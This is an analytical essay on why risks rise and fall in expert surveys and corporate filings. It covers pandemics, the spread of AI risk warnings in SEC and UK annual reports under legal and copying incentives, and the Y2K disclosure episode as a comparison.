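Respondents to the Forum's survey were supposed to judge impact as if the event had happened, so its timing was irrelevant. They ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact in January 2020 and first a year later. Besides failing to foresee when a pandemic would come, they had therefore given it less weight than they would after seeing one. For likelihood over the next ten years, infectious diseases rose only to fourth in 2021, according to *Contagious diseases, climate change 'key global risks'*, which also reports that 58% saw them as a critical threat within two years.

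The Forum can also point out that its earlier editions described the danger, and the high rankings in 2007 and 2008 support this. But those rankings also show that respondents knew of the risk and later ranked other risks above it. The two insurers, AXA and Allianz, did not defend their own respondents and said in their announcements that the risk had been underestimated.

### Back down the list

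Pandemics topped AXA's expert ranking for one edition. They were third in 2021 (AXA, 2021) and fifth in 2022 (Atlas Magazine, *Top 10 global risks in 2022*, 2022). Atlas Magazine reported that they fell to ninth in 2023, the sharpest fall of any risk. That was one place below their 2019 position. They do not appear in the 2026 top ten that Ipsos published, and they have also dropped out of Allianz's top ten.

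Pandemics fell in AXA's ranking partly because other risks moved above them. Geopolitical instability and energy risks overtook them between 2021 and 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. Energy risks had not been in the previous top ten. AI entered the top ten in 2023, above pandemics. AXA's *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) included social fragmentation as a new option. It ranked seventh, which moved every risk below it down a place.

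Whether the rest of the fall was reasonable depends on the period each survey asked about. Allianz respondents who named a pandemic as a risk for 2021 were right, since lockdowns and travel bans continued, and so were those who stopped naming it once vaccines had brought the disease under better control. Such a large swing is harder to justify in AXA's survey, which asked about the next five to ten years, because the chance of a new pandemic over that period was much the same in 2019, 2020 and 2023. Experts who named pandemics in 2020 may have meant the lasting damage from Covid-19, but if they were judging the chance of another pandemic, most of the rise and fall came from changes in attention.

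Specialists still regard pandemics as a hazard. Marani and his colleagues expected the yearly probability of extreme epidemics to rise by up to three times in the coming decades, as environmental change brings people into more contact with animal diseases. In September 2026 the World Economic Forum's *At biosecurity's frontier, risks and resilience are on the rise* described biological threats as growing. In the opinion of its author, Amanda Wolthuizen, a senior manager at Imperial College London, natural outbreaks are still more likely than deliberate ones, but the deliberate threat is increasing.

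Respondents to the first UN survey, in 2024, also thought the danger remained, and 41% expected a new pandemic to do significant harm to much of humanity between 2025 and 2031. At 2% a year, the chance over those seven years would be about 13%, although respondents may have been counting milder pandemics too. Biorisks ranked 11th of 28 for importance and a new pandemic 12th, both within half a point of tenth place. The UN also counted both among eleven "global vulnerabilities", risks that respondents considered important and thought multilateral institutions were poorly prepared for.

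In 2024, biorisks or a new pandemic were among the top ten risks in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Sub-Saharan Africa. By 2026, after the largest loss of perceived importance in the United Nations survey, both had left the top ten in every region, according to allAfrica. The new fear of a large war could have pushed them down the ranking, but that cannot explain why their scores fell. The fall was less unusual on the question of how soon a risk might strike, where biorisks dropped eight places, large-scale pollution ten and biodiversity decline 17, Xinhua reported.

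## Disclosure rules, lawsuits and copying between firms

AXA's experts moved pandemics back down their list of risks within three years of Covid-19. Companies rarely remove warnings from their legal filings, because US law gives them good reasons to add a warning and few to delete one. Managers who answer risk surveys often work with the lawyers and risk staff who draft these filings. AI could therefore enter a risk ranking because companies had added it to their filings, even if no AI system had failed.

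### What the law requires

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies that sell securities to describe their main risks since 1982, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. In 2005 it extended the requirement to annual and quarterly reports. The current rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, calls for the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky, and discourages listing risks that could apply to any company. A fact is *material* if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold.

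That test concerns investors, so harm to other people counts only if it may cost the company money. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Like Allianz's survey, filings mostly cover AI's risks to the company.

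### Cheap to add, awkward to delete

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if the forecasts came with "meaningful cautionary statements". A company that predicts strong growth from an AI product and then misses its target can point to the warning in its risk factors. The protection does not cover statements about existing facts, and judges can reject a warning that is too vague.

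Lawyers add so many warnings because drafting one costs little compared with losing a lawsuit. If losing a lawsuit would cost L, and a warning lowers the chance of losing by d, the warning is worth adding whenever d × L exceeds the cost of drafting it. If a lost suit costs $10 million and a paragraph costs $2,000, the paragraph pays for itself by lowering the chance of losing by 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000. At that price a lawyer would recommend warning about AI under almost any estimate of the hazard, so a reader can infer little from the warning alone about how likely the company thinks the harm is.

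Companies gain almost nothing by deleting a warning, and a deletion can suggest that the danger has passed, which must then be true. In the incident study, companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 852 cases, and they dropped it by their next filing in only seven. Those seven followed settled lawsuits or the end of temporary arrangements for reviewing content. The study looked only one filing ahead, though, and companies had little reason to delete AI warnings while AI was spreading.

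In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that pure silence, even about something SEC rules require companies to disclose, cannot support a private suit under the main anti-fraud rule, although the SEC can still act. Companies run more legal risk when they describe something that has already happened as hypothetical. The SEC settled such charges with Altaba (formerly Yahoo), Facebook and the publisher Pearson. A careful company would therefore update its warnings after an incident, but few do. Allmendinger and colleagues found 845 incidents where the company's filings carried the warning both before and after. In 45% of them the company left the passage unchanged, and in another 44% it reworded the passage without adding anything about the risk.

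SEC chair Paul Atkins wants companies to shorten their risk disclosures. In February 2026 he argued that they should not have to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency" to protect themselves from lawsuits brought with hindsight (Bloomberg Law, *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures*, 2026). He suggested a shared public list of common hazards, or a rule protecting companies that leave out the effects of widely publicised events (Foley & Lardner, *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce supports legal protection for omitting events that would affect most companies. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, replied that for common risks investors most need to know how each company is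 exposed. If the SEC adopts such a rule, many AI warnings could disappear from filings even though the risk has not changed.

### Do investors learn anything from the text?

Several studies suggest that companies' risk factor sections contain useful information. John Campbell and four colleagues found in 2014 that companies facing greater risk wrote longer sections and gave more space to the kinds of risk they were most exposed to. Investors also reacted to these disclosures. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) measured how specific the sections were by the proportion of the text made up of names, places, dates and amounts of money. When a company filed a more specific section, its share price moved more and analysts could judge its risk better.

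Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang (2019) found that such text can lose value over time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, markets reacted when a company gave more warnings about difficulty raising money than its circumstances would predict. The reaction weakened after the crisis, which is consistent with companies having begun to add warnings mainly for legal protection.

The evidence on AI is similarly mixed. *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes research in which companies that disclosed their use of AI later had faster growth in sales and investment, but also more volatile shares. Another study, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices reacted less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that risk, which suggests that investors had taken the warning into account. But these results come mostly from years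 when disclosure still distinguished one company from another, which it can't do if almost every large company warns about AI.

### How AI spread through the filings

The best-known count comes from the Conference Board, a business research organisation, and covers the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The share of these companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 58% in 2024, according to Vien's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a 'material risk'* (2025). It had reached 72% by 15 August 2025, and the Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports 83% by December. Companies whose financial years end between June and September file after mid-August, so part of the last 11-point rise may come from reports missing from the earlier count. The Conference Board defines AI broadly, to include robotics and automation.

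Two wider counts are lower but rose over the same period. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US companies. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by companies listed in the UK. The table lists the results by the year companies published their reports.

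| Companies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 12% | 58% | 72% by August, 83% by December |
| All US companies filing annual reports | About 6% | – | 43% |
| UK-listed companies (share of reports) | 10% | 30% | 41% |

Studies disagree about which AI risks companies emphasise. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* found that reputational damage was the most common, cited by 38% of S&P 500 companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. Only 41 companies, about 8%, mentioned changing regulation. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues labelled the AI warnings of 50 companies by hand, legal risks came first and competition second. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies categorised risks. The Conference Board counted failed projects and faulty products as reputational risks, while the second study counted compliance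 costs, liability and intellectual property as legal risks.

Executives' worries differ from both lists. In a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, 58% named cybersecurity and data breaches among the most significant AI risks to their company, and 27% named legal liability.

Companies have added warnings much faster than they have added oversight. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% to 2.7%, and 9% of the surveyed executives called their companies very prepared for AI regulation. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) reports that the shareholder adviser ISS reviewed more than 3,000 US companies and found 245 that disclosed some board oversight of AI. Directors serve for years, so their skills were bound to change more slowly than warnings that lawyers rewrite annually. Still, one would also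 expect this gap if adding a warning takes far less money and effort than supervising AI.

### How many warnings are specific?

Jaworski and Sutton graded each UK passage on AI risk as *boilerplate*, *moderate* or *substantive*. A boilerplate passage, such as a remark that AI evolves quickly and may affect the business, could appear unchanged in almost any report. A moderate passage names an area of concern, such as compliance with AI rules. A substantive passage explains how the harm would occur and what the company is doing about it, for example by stating a budget and a deadline for making particular systems comply with a law.

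In 2025, 41.2% of the UK reports mentioned AI as a risk. Of those mentions, about 10% were substantive (4.3% of all the reports), 79% moderate and 11% boilerplate. Companies have written many more warnings since 2023, but these proportions have barely changed, so the warnings have not become more detailed.

The 4.3% probably understates how much useful detail the reports contain. Each report received the grade that most of its passages had, so one detailed paragraph among five vague ones would not have counted. Most warnings also name the kind of harm, which makes them better than filler.

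Allmendinger and colleagues sampled 94 incidents for which the company had already disclosed the type of risk in its US filings. They judged 46 of the warnings specific to the kind of system involved, 43 general and five irrelevant. Of the specific warnings, 26 came from Tesla, whose filings describe crashes that happened with its driver-assistance system switched on. Only five of Alphabet's 27 warnings were specific. A company with a record of a particular harm can describe it in detail, but most companies still have no such record for AI.

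Growth in text about AI in company filings also overstates growth in the use of AI. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, studied S&P 500 filings from 2017 to 2025. Passages about AI rose from 29 per 100 filings in 2017–2022 to 185 in 2023–2025, while passages reporting that the company was using AI rose from about 8 to 25. The share reporting use therefore fell from 26% to 13%. Most of the other passages were general or unclear, though Karasan notes that some, such as risk warnings, may still be informative. Passages reporting use roughly tripled, so the extra text has some basis in what companies do.

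### Copying between firms

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field come to resemble each other for three reasons. A government or powerful customer may force a practice on them, they may copy successful rivals when they are unsure what to do, or their staff may share the same training and advisers. All three could affect risk factor disclosures, since the SEC requires them, nobody knows the right amount to write about AI, and many companies use the same law and audit firms.

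Advisers have also told their clients what others were disclosing. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues list reports by the law firms Weil and Orrick, the accountants Deloitte, and the Center for Audit Quality, an organisation for the audit profession, that count AI mentions in filings. Weil published in October 2023, a few months before companies filed their next annual reports. A company lawyer who read that rivals were warning about AI could easily have argued for doing the same. Shared drafting software may also make filings more alike, since Esade's *When AI writes risk* reports a 38% rise in AI-generated text in US risk factors after ChatGPT appeared.

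If companies copy each other's risk warnings, we would expect some to warn about AI even when it matters little to their own business. In the reports for 2024, 26% of US companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, and only 7% did the reverse. Copying would explain this, but so would outside threats, since a bank that uses no AI can still be attacked by criminals who use it.

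Allmendinger and colleagues directly tested whether companies copy each other's risk disclosures. If companies learn from the first to disclose a risk, disclosure should spread gradually from that company. Tesla warned about driver-assistance failures in 2016, and Microsoft about biased data and flawed algorithms in 2018, but by the end of 2022 no type of AI risk appeared in the filings of more than 10% of the companies studied. After ChatGPT's release, the share disclosing any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 46% two years later, with increases across many types of risk at once.

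The researchers conclude that companies responded to a shared shock rather than following the early adopters. Their test is evidence against slow imitation of a leader, but it is much weaker evidence against imitation that lawyers and auditors could cause. A firm that advises dozens of clients can send them all the same advice before the same filing season, which would also look like a shared shock. A better test would compare companies that use the same law firm and check whether their warnings appeared together and used the same words.

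Companies' own AI incidents explain little about when they start disclosing AI risks. Of the study's 972 cases in which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Similar incidents at other companies preceded 98% of the cases, but such incidents are so common that the figure cannot show who learned from whom.

### The dates of laws and lawsuits

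If legal duties pushed AI up companies' lists, the rises should follow the main legal events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the main terms |
| March 2024 | SEC settles its first cases over exaggerated claims about AI |
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | EU bans on certain AI uses begin to apply |
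| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose AI models |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes delaying the duties on high-risk AI systems |

The largest rise came too early for most of these events. Of the 972 new disclosures, 27% appeared in the first quarter of 2024, months before the AI Act entered into force. The rise among S&P 500 companies from 12% to 58% also came largely in that filing season. Companies may have anticipated the Act, since risk factors are about the future and negotiators had agreed on its terms in December 2023. But few warnings followed in the two years after the Commission proposed the law in 2021.

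The SEC's cases concern *AI washing*, meaning exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. The first two, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, ended with penalties of $400,000 in total, a tiny part of the $8.2 billion in payments and penalties that the SEC obtained that financial year. Later cases included one in January 2025 against Presto Automation, which sold ordering technology to restaurants. Such cases give companies a reason to describe AI's limits, but they came too late to explain the warnings of early 2024. Earlier speeches by Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, may have had some effect on those warnings.

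Shareholder suits over AI also increased after the warnings did. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks securities class actions, counted seven related to AI in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Companies now report AI cases in the legal proceedings section of their annual reports (Morrison, 2026, *AI Legal Risk Disclosure, SEC Scrutiny, and Legal Proceedings*). Such suits are a plausible reason for companies' later additions to their risk factors.

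The timing of the AI Act fits the surveys better than the filings. Two of its stages began to apply between Allianz's 2025 ranking and the fieldwork for the next one, in which AI rose sharply. But AI ranked lower in Europe, where the Act applies directly, than in Allianz's other regions. Concern also did not visibly fall after the Commission proposed the delay. About two months later, in early 2026, the Bank of England's respondents named AI more often than ever. This survey is weak evidence, since British firms were answering a question about the financial system, and uncertainty about a law can worry managers as much as the law itself.

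By early 2024 many large US companies had warned investors about AI, yet AI was still tenth in Allianz's next ranking. Disclosure alone evidently did not persuade executives to name AI among their top three risks. Disclosure could still have had a slower effect, if a new line in the annual report led to an entry in the risk register and then to a board discussion.

### Comparing jurisdictions and industries

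The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) links the surge in AI warnings among 350 large European companies to EU rules, including fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act. But it attributes the American surge mainly to wider business use of AI and to expected scrutiny from investors and others.

Its own survey of chief executives gives little support to that distinction. Changing AI regulation and governance requirements concerned 25.3% of those in Europe and 24.9% of those in North America. AI in general was a source of risk for 34.5% in Europe and 35.8% in North America.

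However, American companies are an imperfect comparison group because many must obey EU rules. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) lists four ways the Act can affect an organisation outside the EU: the law may apply directly, a customer may write the Act's requirements into a contract, the organisation may need evidence of good AI governance to win European business, or regulators and the public may examine its use of AI. Large companies may also adopt EU standards everywhere to keep access to the EU market, a pattern called the *Brussels effect*, which *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) predicts the Act will strengthen. A fairer test would compare US companies that have large European sales with similar companies that have none, such as local utilities and regional banks, but the studies above do not make this comparison.

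Britain has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, but AI warnings still spread quickly there, so a domestic AI law is not necessary for such a rise. If regulation had driven the increase, a growing proportion of the British company reports that mention AI risk should have mentioned regulatory risk. The proportions below are calculated from Jaworski and Sutton's yearly figures.

| Year | Reports mentioning AI risk | Of these, mentioning regulation | Of these, mentioning cybersecurity |
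|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 54% | 32% |
| 2021 | 4.2% | 43% | 33% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 50% | 33% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 52% | 42% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 50% | 59% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 50% | 62% |

The proportion mentioning regulation stayed at about half while the number of warnings rose roughly fifteenfold, and the proportion mentioning cybersecurity nearly doubled. These categories are rough, because the model's labels overlapped with a human annotator's by only a third on average. Among the 339 reports collected by April 2026, the proportion mentioning regulation rose to 70%, but almost every other category rose too, and reports from early in the year may not be typical.

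General disclosure rules may have a larger effect than AI law. On the London Stock Exchange's Main Market, 57.8% of 2025 reports mentioned AI as a risk, against 6.4% on AIM, its market for smaller companies. The gap in reported AI use was much narrower, at 55.6% against 30.4%. AIM companies must describe their principal risks but are exempt from the UK Corporate Governance Code and the main listing rules. However, they are also smaller, with fewer staff to write reports, and Jaworski and Sutton did not validate their method on AIM filings, so the difference in rules may not explain the whole gap.

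Heavily regulated industries did not clearly lead in warning about AI. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of S&P 500 companies warning about it rose from 14 to 63 in finance, from 5 to 47 in health care and from 8 to 48 among industrial companies. Finance started ahead, as the regulatory account predicts, but its count grew 4.5-fold while the industrial count grew sixfold. Among all US companies, software firms, which are the most exposed to AI, warned most often.

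The Allianz list also has a separate category for "changes in legislation and regulation", which ranked fourth in both 2025 and 2026. Its share rose by at most ten points, based on the shares of the risks ranked just above and below it, while AI's rose by 22. If anxiety about new law had risen generally, the category would have gained more. However, respondents had only three choices, so many who worried about AI rules may have chosen AI and not legislation.

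Regulators and executives may be responding to the same hazard. EU legislators expanded the draft AI Act in 2023 to cover general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, at about the time companies began to revise their risk factors. Even where a law came before a company's warning, both could be reactions to what the technology had begun to do. Regulation can also be a hazard itself. An executive who names AI as a risk because a breach of the Act could cost 7% of worldwide turnover is describing a real threat to the company, even if its AI systems never harm anyone.

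## The year 2000 problem: a risk with a deadline

American companies had rushed to warn investors about a technology once before. In early 1997 one annual report in ten mentioned the year 2000 problem, and a year later seven in ten did. The problem, also known as Y2K or the millennium bug, was a fault in computer programs that many people feared would cause widespread failures on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and the date passed with only minor trouble. People still disagree about whether the spending prevented a disaster or was mostly unnecessary.

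### Two missing digits

Computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers stored only the last two digits of the year, writing 98 for 1998. They expected owners to replace these systems long before 2000, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. But many of the programs were still running. A program that subtracted two-digit years to find a person's age would calculate that someone born in 1960 was 39 in 1999 (99 − 60) but −60 in 2000 (00 − 60). It might then stop, fail to pay a pension or print nonsense.

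Programmers knew how to repair this. They could expand every year to four digits, or use *windowing*, in which the program reads two-digit years below a chosen pivot, such as 50, as 20xx and the rest as 19xx. Windowing is a smaller change, but the fault returns when the pivot year arrives. Most of the work was finding the dates, which could appear anywhere in millions of lines of code.

Chips embedded in equipment such as lifts and pumps were harder to fix, because owners often had to replace the whole device. These chips led people to worry about nearly everything with a microprocessor, not just old mainframe computers.

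### From the computer department to the board

Computer specialists had discussed the fault since the 1980s, but politicians took little notice until the mid-1990s. In December 1996, US congressman John Dingell asked the SEC how well prepared the securities industry and listed companies were. SEC staff counted how many company filings contained the phrase "Year 2000", which gives a rough measure of concern at a time when no modern risk ranking existed. The SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998) reports the results.

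| Filings | Share containing "Year 2000" |
|---|---|
| Annual reports, January–April 1997 | 10% |
| Quarterly reports after the staff's first guidance, October 1997 | 25% |
| Annual reports after the revised guidance, January 1998 | 70% |

Both increases followed guidance from the regulator, so legal duties explain them better than they explain the first wave of AI warnings, which came before most of the relevant rules. But the deadline was also approaching, so companies would probably have written more about the problem anyway.

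Many of these companies had done little beyond mentioning the problem. Of those whose filings the SEC reviewed in 1998, 56% were still assessing their systems and 27% had finished the assessment, according to ESJ's trade press article *Countdown to Year 2000* (1998).

In July 1998 the SEC issued formal guidance requiring a company to discuss Y2K if it had not finished assessing its systems, or if the consequences would be material "without taking into account the company's efforts to avoid those consequences". Unless a company had largely finished testing, it had to assume that its repairs would fail and describe the consequences. It also had to report its progress, its costs, its most reasonably likely worst case and its contingency plans. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt wrote to executives at more than 9,000 companies about the guidance, and that December the staff sent letters to 973 companies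 whose reports still did not mention the problem.

SEC staff then compared filings from before and after the guidance for 349 companies that did discuss Y2K. The table gives some of the results from the SEC's 1999 report on readiness.

| Subject disclosed | Annual report for 1997 | Quarterly report to September 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to computer systems | 76% | 98% |
| Exposure through suppliers and other third parties | 32% | 87% |
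| Estimated future cost | 19% | 60% |
| Worst-case scenario | 0% | 68% |
| Contingency plans | 0% | 59% |

These companies wrote much more specific warnings once the regulator told them what to cover. Because the warnings were made on a gross basis, they could also multiply while repairs were reducing the danger. A risk ranking has the same ambiguity if the organisers do not tell respondents whether to allow for their own precautions. Two executives facing the same danger could then answer differently, one considering the harm to an unprotected company and the other the harm still likely after its defences.

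Fear of lawsuits discouraged companies from sharing what they knew about faulty products and successful repairs. In October 1998, the U.S. Congress tried to remove this obstacle with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*. Under the Act, a plaintiff generally could not use a company's labelled readiness statement to prove that its contents were true. A company was liable for a false statement only if the plaintiff proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that the statement was material and that the company knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless about its accuracy. Until July 2001, the Act also let competitors cooperate on repairs without breaking antitrust law. It did not protect statements in SEC filings from securities suits.

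Governments also ran publicity campaigns. The United States held two "Y2K action weeks" for small businesses. Britain gave its agency Action 2000 £70 million for a training programme aimed at small and medium-sized firms. Yet in February 1999 the Senate committee complained that many boards saw Y2K as a purely technical matter that did not need executives' attention. It later credited its own letters to companies with helping to move responsibility from technical staff to top management.

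### Estimates of the cost

The Senate committee collected several estimates in its final report, Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

| Source of estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | about $100 billion | – |
| IDC, a technology research firm | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | – |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | – | $500 billion |

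The highest American estimate is more than twice the lowest, partly because nobody agreed on how to count. Many organisations assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code. The SEC told companies that had replaced a system early because of Y2K to include the new system's full price, even if they had already planned to buy it later. This overstates the cost of the problem, because the company also got a newer system. Gartner and IDC sold technology advice, so they had some interest in high figures, although the government's estimate was also very large.

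Forecasts of the damage were even less reliable. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. Testing in the last quarter of 1999 put the failure rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

### What failed

The committee found reports of hundreds of computer problems after 1 January 2000. The owners quickly corrected most of them, and none caused serious disruption. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. A bank problem caused a one-day delay in $50 million of payments from Medicare, the US health programme for older people. A military satellite intelligence system failed at its ground station, and seven American nuclear plants had minor faults in systems unrelated to safety. Abroad, X-ray machines malfunctioned in Norwegian hospitals, and a boiler pump failure left 8,900 people in the Russian far east without heating. The committee could not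 verify every report or confirm that Y2K had caused each failure.

Repairs and public alarm also did damage. In Milwaukee, software the phone company had updated for Y2K filled the directory's government listings with errors. Lamonts Apparel, an American department store chain, partly blamed its bankruptcy filing on unexpected Y2K costs. A Philippine bank closed for a day to limit cash withdrawals. The Australian Treasury had considered lost confidence the greatest immediate threat, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

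Organisations probably had more failures than they reported, since they gained nothing by publicising them. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents on the website of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their problems (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). But a national power cut is far harder to hide than a faulty payroll, so underreporting cannot conceal the kind of disaster that forecasters had feared.

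### The case that most of the money was wasted

The Australian economist John Quiggin predicted before 2000 that little would go wrong. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K had been wasted. His main evidence was that countries, small firms and schools that did little to prepare had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italy repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but European countries that had done little had no serious trouble.

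Quiggin thought most organisations should have chosen *fix on failure*, repairing ordinary systems when they broke and doing advance work only on the few that had to run continuously. The American government's own account partly supports this view. Before the new year, surveys found that more than 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them.

Quiggin also argued that the evidence was clear by mid-1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, and Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. But if critical failures occur independently, seeing none in a year is quite possible unless more than about three were expected that year. If those three were 35% of the total, the total would be between eight and nine, leaving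 five or six for 2000 and after. Gartner also expected embedded chips to fail mostly at the turn of the year, so a quiet 1999 was weaker evidence about them.

Quiggin attributes the spending to how blame would have fallen on managers. A manager who recommended fixing systems only when they failed would get little credit for the savings but would be blamed for any breakdown. One who recommended checking everything could always say that the checks had worked. The threat of lawsuits made this imbalance worse, particularly in the United States, and Quiggin thinks it helps explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries. Similarly, an executive who leaves AI out of a risk register may face awkward questions later, while few people will criticise one who includes it.

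### The case that the repairs worked

The Senate committee judged the spending necessary and gave several reasons for the quiet start to 2000 in other countries. Late starters used American software tools, learned from earlier mistakes, and did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders had realised. Multinational companies repaired their foreign operations and pressed local suppliers to prepare. Some organisations set their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the fault, and others switched to manual working or kept extra staff on duty.

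Some of the failures support the idea that software makers had protected their customers. Merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to CyberCash's payment software charged their customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland lost access to its accounts because it had not upgraded its accounting program. One repair by a software maker could protect thousands of small firms that had never thought about Y2K, if they installed it. But these were also failures that a firm could fix afterwards, the approach Quiggin recommended.

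Quiggin found the argument about shared protection inconsistent. The official view had been that every organisation must check large numbers of individual devices, and America could not have done that work for Italy. He asked why Australia shouldn't also have relied on other countries' repairs if it was safe to do so. Some countries had to go first, but that does not justify each of them checking everything.

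He also does not accept that Italy escaped because it had fewer computers. It had plenty, and the standard account implied that countries with older systems should have suffered more. Italy did have some failures. Court computer systems broke down in Naples and Venice, and one in Bari erased its data for 1999. But Britain had prepared well, and surveys still found failures at about 5% of its private firms.

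### What each side's evidence can show

A quiet New Year in a country that spent heavily on repairs is weak evidence of how dangerous the fault was. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the fault would have done serious damage without repairs, and that repairs prevent such damage 90% of the time. The country would then have a quiet New Year 90% of the time if the danger was serious and always if it was minor. A quiet New Year therefore lowers the probability of a serious danger only from 50% to 47%.

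A quiet New Year in an unprepared country should be much stronger evidence that the danger was not serious. If serious danger would have left such a country unharmed only one time in ten, the same calculation lowers the probability of serious danger to 9%. But if repairs made elsewhere would have protected the country six times in ten, the probability falls only to 38%. The strength of the evidence from Italy therefore depends on how much other countries' repairs protected it, which nobody measured.

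Italy had also worked on its critical systems, so its experience is good evidence that checking everything else added little, but weak evidence that the critical repairs were unnecessary. Quiggin accepts that those repairs were needed. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, he describes the work in large organisations as a success for the programmers who did it. One of his readers, who had worked on software for medical laboratories, replied that the team had found faults that would have affected a company testing samples for millions of patients.

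The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. The spending is easiest to justify for large systems such as welfare payments, laboratories and air traffic control, and hardest to justify for small firms and office equipment. Whether the total was justified also depends on when people made the decision. The committee relied on what it knew in 1998 and early 1999, before tests showed how few chips would fail, so the spending could have been reasonable on the evidence available even if it turned out to be expensive.

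Neither main judge was neutral, since Quiggin had publicly predicted the outcome and the committee had urged the spending. A proper study could have compared similar firms that had and had not made repairs, but neither the American nor the Australian government did one. *A precautionary tale* (2002), in the journal *Futures*, found little discussion of whether the spending was justified. The most common response was that the spending had been worth it "just to be on the safe side".

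The same difficulty affects any risk ranking that persuades people to act. If executives rank a risk first, spend heavily to prevent it and then see no harm, the ranking may have been either a false alarm or a useful warning. Judging the ranking by whether the harm occurred is therefore unfair. A fairer test would compare their organisations with similar ones that did not act.

### AI and Y2K

In October 2026 Tim Walsh, head of the American arm of the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, told *Fortune* "I don't think AI is Y2K," adding that "something's happening and it's really, really big" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*). KPMG had surveyed 400 chief executives of large American companies, and 85% said cybercrime and weak cybersecurity would affect their company's prosperity over the next three years. Asked why they were spending more on cybersecurity,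 78% cited AI-powered deception and targeted attacks. Walsh also called cyber defence work a "multi-billion dollar business opportunity" for KPMG, so the firm has a commercial interest in this concern, as consultants had in Y2K.

That interest and the incentives around blame that Quiggin describes would both push AI up a risk ranking whether or not the danger was large. Someone who expects AI to be another Y2K could cite them, but they show only that concern could exceed the hazard. People had the same incentives to warn about Y2K faults that were real.

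The comparison also fails at a more basic level, because Y2K had a date, after which everyone could see what had happened. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and organisations closed programmes they had meant to run for years. Concern about AI has no such end point, so respondents can keep naming AI as a risk for as long as they expect the harm to come later.

Y2K was also one known fault with a known repair, and engineers could test whether the repair had worked. In spring 1999, American securities firms simulated trading across the new year. The first four days of tests produced more than 260,000 successful results and four Y2K errors. "AI risk" covers wrong answers, biased decisions, criminal misuse, lost jobs and falling share prices, and no single repair or test deals with all of them. Criminals can also change their methods in response to a company's defences. These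 differences make AI's risks harder to prevent and measure, but not necessarily larger.

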